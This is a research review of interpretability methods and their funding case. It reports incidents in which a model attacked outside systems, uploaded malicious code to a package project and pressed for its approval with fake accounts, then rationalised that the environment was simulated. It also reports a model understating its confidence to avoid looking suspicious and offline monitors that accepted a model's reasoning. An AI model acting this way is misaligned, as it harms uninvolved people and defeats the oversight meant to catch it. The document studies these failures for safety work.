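| Showed each tool output to a separate copy of the model, without the preceding context | The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly said so about 1% of the time |
| Added evidence that the network was real, just before the model committed to its plan | Statements that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the rate of out-of-bounds actions stayed at about 45% |
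| Added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet | The model never continued by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package |
| Reminded the model which systems were in scope | It stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came last, and 40% if it came three turns earlier |
| Asked about real harm in a note described as private | The model acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time, compared with 13% otherwise |

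The model could evidently recognise a real system when it wasn't already committed to a plan. Moderate evidence changed what it wrote but not its actions, and only an unambiguous statement stopped the upload. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, but found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

The researchers then looked for the same discrepancy in the model's activations, using two tools. One of them, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word. In sentences that called the environment simulated but contained no words of doubt such as "probably" or "perhaps", the lens detected such words at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. This suggests some hidden doubt, but a model that sincerely thought a simulation likely and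 left out "probably" could produce the same result.

The other tool was a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which puts activations into words. In 234 actions, the model explicitly described the environment as simulated, but for 44 of these (19%), the NLA's text indicated that the environment was real. In one of the 44, the model wrote about a simulated payment page while the NLA's text described a real one that had just loaded.

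To interpret the 19%, we would need to know how often the NLA produces such text in an exercise that really is simulated. The word "real" might only mean that a page had loaded properly. The NLA could also be reflecting the tool outputs, most of which looked real in isolation, rather than what the model had concluded from them. Anthropic calls the white-box results inconclusive on their own and "weakly suggestive" that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state.

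The researchers also looked for rationalisation. They asked the model whether its actions could do harm, and examined 2,430 answers in which it said that the actions were harmless and the environment was simulated. In 103 of these (4%), NLA descriptions repeatedly mentioned something like building a justification for continuing. Anthropic notes that the model was in fact writing an argument for continuing, so the NLA may simply have described that text.

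A similar analysis of a second model, which had attacked outside systems in a separate exercise, included a comparison group. When asked whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real, this model indicated in 225 of 300 answers that it would not, but in 210 of those it carried on anyway. The NLA gave a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of the 210. It gave no reliable sign in the comparison group, the answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. If that group was only the other 15 answers, it is weak evidence, because even if signs were as common there as in the 210, there would be a 48% chance of finding none.

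The internal evidence agreed with the other evidence, but Anthropic's two main conclusions would hold without it. The company trusts the model's written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions the most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is odd, given that the investigation started from doubts about the model's own account, but it is probably fair because NLAs so often produce false statements.

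Anthropic did not find a single root cause of the biased reasoning either. It found examples in records of the model's reinforcement learning, but the rate did not rise during training, so the training tasks probably weren't rewarding it directly. Adding more training environments aimed at alignment reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, so Anthropic has a plausible remedy without a full explanation of the cause.

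### A disagreement that internal evidence might settle

A second incident left a more specific question open. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 test runs by UK AISI, which had deliberately allowed internet access. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project whose developer had nothing to do with the test, then used fake accounts to press for the code's approval.

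According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI both found that newer models behaved this way far less. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have helped, but UK AISI could not rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test.

Behaviour in the test can't distinguish these explanations, because the models would behave well under either. Researchers could try using steering to suppress the newer models' awareness of being tested, as Lindsey's team did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and see whether the bad behaviour returns. If it does, they would still have to show that the steering had not caused it directly.

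In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI incident, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the result is weak evidence of what they would do on the real internet.

### How far Anthropic trusts its monitors

Anthropic also checked whether its current monitors would have caught the earlier incidents. Its live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. A newer set of offline monitors, which read a model's chain of thought afterwards, missed the PyPI attack because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

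This differs from the failure Lindsey worries about most. Mythos 5 wrote at length, and misleadingly, about whether the internet was real. A monitor that reads activations might help in both cases, since it doesn't rely on the model's argument.

Some monitors that Anthropic runs in production are now based on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, and the NLA result from the PyPI case helps to show why. A signal that appears in 19% of the relevant actions would almost certainly appear somewhere in a run with 234 of them. But if it also appeared by mistake in 1% of harmless actions, and the mistakes were independent, a harmless run of 200 actions would have an 87% chance of raising an alarm. The monitor could still help decide which runs a person should read first.

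This limit also matters for Amodei's goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems by 2027. If interpretability could do that, it would be a strong candidate for a primary defence. Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal that Mythos 5 had misalignment of this severity, so they missed at least one serious problem. "By 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year. If it means the start, Anthropic had four weeks left when the team published its update.

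An outside review gives further reason for caution. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training.

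They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers outside the two organisations can't check those examples. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

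The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The monitoring described there includes automated review after the fact, checks on code changes and classifiers that block actions, so METR's doubts don't show how well the activation-based monitors work. The doubts do make better monitoring more urgent, because if the case for low risk depends mostly on what models can't yet do, it will weaken as they improve.

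### Urgency, tractability and what the change shows

Lindsey gives two reasons for the change: urgent problems and the success of one kind of tool. It is hard to tell how much each contributed because they arrived at about the same time. The timing suggests that the incidents were not the whole cause, since the team's priorities had been shifting for about a year by December 2026, while Anthropic disclosed the first of the attacks in July.

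Even if work on complete explanation were going well, urgency would be a reason to postpone it. A team that has to explain an attack this month can't wait for an account of every mechanism in the model. However, security measures could have prevented these attacks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to failures in both operational security and the models' alignment, and the company believes the PyPI attack would not have happened if the test had been isolated from the internet as intended. Interpretability is needed more when such barriers fail or when a model needs internet access to do its job.

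The difficulty of finding a complete explanation is better evidence against that aim, but only against pursuing it now, on production models, with the methods the team has tried. Nobody has shown that a complete explanation is impossible. Other researchers have kept making progress on small networks, and the 5 to 10 years that Amodei allowed for a reliable scan have barely begun.

The new work also can't do everything that a complete explanation might have done. METR complained that Anthropic could not confidently rule out misalignment. Better monitors would catch more cases, and better investigations would explain more of them afterwards, but neither can establish that a model has no other problem. The update doesn't identify another way to establish this.

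## Arguments for putting the effort elsewhere

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have turned away from complete explanations, but both still pay people to study activations. Some critics think the field has asked the wrong questions from the start. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) made the most sweeping case in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, which appeared in AI Frontiers a few weeks after Amodei's essay comparing interpretability to an MRI. They want funders to scale down attempts to reverse-engineer models, and to plan on the assumption that they will fail.

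### Complex systems and short explanations

Hendrycks and Hiscott treat a neural network as a complex system, with huge numbers of parts joined by weak, nonlinear connections. Scientists rarely explain such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons. A driver often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next, because too many small influences affected the choice. Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to assume that a model reaches its decisions through steps a person could follow.

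They also argue that a frontier model is too large for a short explanation to capture. Its weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, developers presumably wouldn't have needed the terabytes. A summary could still describe the main patterns, but it would leave out the rare cases that no simple rule covers, and the risks often lie in those cases.

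Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved a version of this argument. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to compute the probability of every answer the model might give. Leaving out some small terms, their theorem says:

length of explanation + surprise ≥ complexity of the right answer

Surprise, complexity and explanation length are all measured in bits. The surprise is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives the right answer. The complexity is the length of the shortest program that turns the question into that answer. The theorem holds because a faithful explanation and a short code that picks out one of the model's possible answers together form such a program. Suppose the shortest program has 1,000,000 bits and the model gives the right answer with probability 1/1,024, a surprise of 10 bits. The explanation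 then needs roughly 999,990 bits, or about 143,000 characters of 7 bits each.

The theorem is weaker for chatbots than it looks. A program can always output an answer by containing its full text, so an answer's complexity can't be much greater than its length. If a chatbot's answers are never longer than a page, the theorem never requires an explanation much longer than a page. It is more restrictive for systems with very long outputs, such as image generators. It doesn't limit partial explanations, and Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the behaviour that matters for a given use.

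The argument about rare cases has at least one counterexample. Gao and colleagues used a short account of the bracket circuit to predict a failure on long lists, which they then found in ordinary models.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. Researchers once had high hopes for feature visualisations, which are images generated to activate one neuron strongly, but typical examples are often too strange to match to any human concept. Saliency maps are supposed to highlight the parts of an input that mattered to a decision, but some barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values, so they can't have shown much about what the network had learned. In 2023 DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that were involved in one task. Those parts performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.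 Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the disappointing results from sparse autoencoders, and they call the field's returns "roughly nonexistent".

Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons instead of single neurons or circuits. Researchers find the pattern for a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress it. Hendrycks and Hiscott report using the method to make models more honest, harder to attack and less knowledgeable about dangerous subjects. They argue that researchers should study these broader patterns because models often keep most of their behaviour even when whole layers are removed.

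This is still work on model internals, and it uses much the same tools as probes and steering vectors. The large laboratories have since moved in this direction too. But steering did far worse than prompting in the AxBench comparison. If losing to a simple baseline counts against sparse autoencoders, it should also count against steering.

### The complaints of 2023

Critics had made many of these points two years earlier. In *The Engineer’s Interpretability Sequence*, a series of 12 posts, Stephen Casper asked why interpretability research had given engineers so few useful tools when it was part of almost every plan for safe AI. He criticised the field's hand-picked examples, toy tasks and reliance on human labour, and said researchers judged their own methods more leniently than other people's.

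Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, went through the ways in which the field was supposed to reduce risk and rejected most of them. Segerie's general view was that whatever you want to do with interpretability, you can probably do it better without. Later work has answered some of the two critics' complaints:

| Complaint in 2023 | Position by late 2026 |
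|---|---|
| No leading model was publicly known to use interpretability in production | Answered. Google and OpenAI monitor models with probes, and Anthropic also uses tools that put activations into words |
| Researchers seldom compared their methods with ordinary alternatives | Largely answered, though the alternatives often win |
| The work needs too much human labour | Partly answered. Agents can label features and run experiments |
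| Nobody learns new facts about the world from a model's internals | Answered in chess |
| A list of features can't show whether a model is dangerous | Stands |
| Detecting deception from internals is out of reach | Mostly stands |

Schut and colleagues extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, lists this work among the field's practical successes.

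Segerie illustrated the complaint about features with one that responds to guns. It might belong to a dangerous system or to one that only recognises dangerous objects, so the feature is neither good nor bad in itself. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, Anthropic later found an example in Claude Mythos Preview, which sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on to get more permissions. Features for security risks were active when it did, but suppressing them made the model more aggressive, apparently because they were also part of the reasoning that restrained it.

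Segerie also predicted that if DeepMind ever announced that it had found deception in a model, it would probably have done so with ordinary prompting. The investigation of Claude Mythos 5 fits this prediction fairly well, since Anthropic's main conclusions did not depend on evidence from the model's internals.

Segerie's preferred alternative, monitoring written reasoning, has held up less well. Segerie expected the first human-level systems to need written reasoning to plan a catastrophe, and thought this reasoning would be much easier to monitor than activations. Written reasoning is still useful evidence, but it is less informative in the newest models, so it is a weaker reason to neglect internals than it was in 2023.

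### Potts's replies, tested

In his paper for the August 2025 meeting, Potts addressed six sceptical objections. The most basic is that good models can't be interpreted, or that faithful explanations become useless as systems grow. Potts answered that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up trying to understand. Later results support him on parts of models but not on whole ones. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all the weights of a small language model, but ARC still can't explain a network with 432 parameters to its own standard. Agents also aren't closed systems. Segerie gave the example of an AI that follows a recipe book, where even a perfect account of its network would leave out the recipes.

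Some engineers think analysis is overrated because they can improve models by trial and error. Potts compared this to structural engineers saying they don't need models of wind shear. He added that anyone who prefers to wait for results should hope somebody else is working on theory. That is a good argument for funding some theory, but the past year has given it little support, because the field has progressed least in theory.

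The objection that interpretability is merely analysis depends largely on how interpretability is defined. Potts replied that the best techniques can also improve models, and Goodfire's later work on Olmo's training data is a good example. But a broad definition can make the field's record look better than it is, for instance by counting Google DeepMind's text-only agents for comparing models as interpretability.

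Potts thought it unfair to say that the field had produced no improvements. He pointed out that the discovery of induction heads, the parts of a network that continue repeated patterns, led to better designs for another type of model. Orgad and colleagues describe a more recent case in which researchers traced a robot's performance back to individual training examples, removed the harmful ones, and got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the data. Yet Orgad and colleagues concede that many lines of research lack decisive evidence that they beat the alternatives for little extra effort. Funders may also disagree about what counts as a success. Segerie listed the influence of induction heads as a harm, because it made AI more capable.

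Another objection comes from Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" that simple methods with more computing power eventually beat systems designed around human knowledge. Potts replied that interpretability needn't produce such designs. For example, studying how transformers represent word order helped researchers find methods that work on much longer texts. Natural language autoencoders support his reply, because they improve with training and contain little human theory, but black-box methods also benefit from scale.

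Potts admitted that he had no success story on safety. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AIs trying to expose weaknesses in its behaviour. He would also invest in interpretability for the time when those tests began to fail.

He could now point to a few stories. Anthropic traced Claude's unexpected replies in Russian to faulty training data, the kind of contribution he had found missing in the GPT-4o case, although the fault was hardly dangerous. Astral Codex Ten describes a case closer to deception, in which Claude Mythos Preview came across the answers to a test, then gave a correct answer but expressed low confidence in it. A tool that translates the model's activations into words produced the statement that higher confidence would "look suspicious". Such tools produce many false statements, but this one fitted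 the model's behaviour, and someone reading only the answer would probably have seen nothing wrong.

### Learning from a model through conversation

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, ask whether people can come to understand a model by talking to it. In agentic interpretability, the model proactively explains things over several turns and adapts to what the person seems to know. The person gradually builds a mental model of the AI that is good enough to reason with. Kim and colleagues value this understanding for its own sake, because they worry that people will otherwise fall behind increasingly capable systems.

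One imagined example is a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, then set puzzles on an unfamiliar concept just beyond what the player can do alone.

Nobody can directly measure how a person understands a model, so Kim and colleagues propose testing whether the person can predict what the model will do in new cases. Such scores need a baseline. Suppose someone discusses refusals with a model and then correctly predicts its response to 85 of 100 new requests. If the model refuses 80 of them, always guessing "refuse" would score 80, so the conversation may have taught the person very little. For concepts they can't check directly, researchers could measure a practical result, such as whether a chess player's rating rises. If the aim is to improve the model, the test is whether it then behaves more as people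 want, though Kim and colleagues accept that other methods might achieve this better.

The experiments would be hard to repeat, because each person's replies are part of the method. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) also warns that the explanation depends on how the conversation goes, and that a fluent reason may not reflect the computation behind an answer. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of people during development, and ending each conversation with a written report that others can check. They also acknowledge that models often can't correctly explain why they behave as they do. Llama, for example, made up mathematics about the prime number, and talking to it for longer might only have produced more made-up mathematics.

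An uncooperative model is a more serious problem. Teaching people and deceiving them both require knowing what they believe, so the ability that makes these conversations useful could also make them misleading. The prediction test might not reveal the deception. If a model behaves honestly in all 100 test cases but would sabotage its developers in a rare situation, a person who believes it is always honest gets a perfect score.

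Kim and colleagues therefore think that methods which examine internals directly may suit high-stakes uses better. They also suggest combining the two approaches by altering a model's activations while asking it to explain what has changed, then comparing its answers with the actual alteration. This would catch some inconsistencies, but researchers would need to understand their own intervention, a problem that work on internals has yet to solve.

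In 2025 Kim and colleagues saw an opportunity to develop these methods while most models were still cooperative. Anthropic initially trusted what Mythos 5 wrote during the PyPI attack, which shows that a model's account can mislead people even when nobody has proved that the model deceived them deliberately.

### What should change a funder's mind

*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* sensibly proposes that research should at least either show improving performance on some task over time or come with a clear argument for why it will eventually be useful. A funder also has to ask whether the same money would achieve more elsewhere. Orgad and colleagues suggest comparing methods with prompting and fine-tuning, and checking that results hold across models and that interventions don't damage unrelated abilities.

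Comparing the total number of problems each method finds can mislead a funder. Suppose a company's models have 100 serious problems and behavioural testing has found 60 of them. Another $1 million spent on testing would find 6 more. The same amount spent on studying the models' internals would find 20, including 12 that testing has already found. Testing finds three times as many problems in total, but the next $1 million would find 8 new problems if spent on internals and only 6 if spent on testing.

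The best evidence for more funding would be a series of serious problems that researchers first found with internal methods and then confirmed in some other way. That evidence would be stronger if the same tools worked on the next model without months of adjustment. If models' reasoning becomes even less readable, funding should also shift towards research on internals, even without better tools, because the main alternative, reading that reasoning, would have become less useful.

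Funders should move money away from interpretability if the 8 extra problems shrink to 2 as black-box auditors improve, or if internal methods keep producing explanations that someone could have got from the text. The decision can differ by method. Probes take little compute and already have a practical use, so poor results from circuits are no reason to stop funding probes. Work on complete explanations may take a decade to become useful, so a better test for it is whether researchers can use it to predict a safety failure in a frontier model before anyone has seen that failure.
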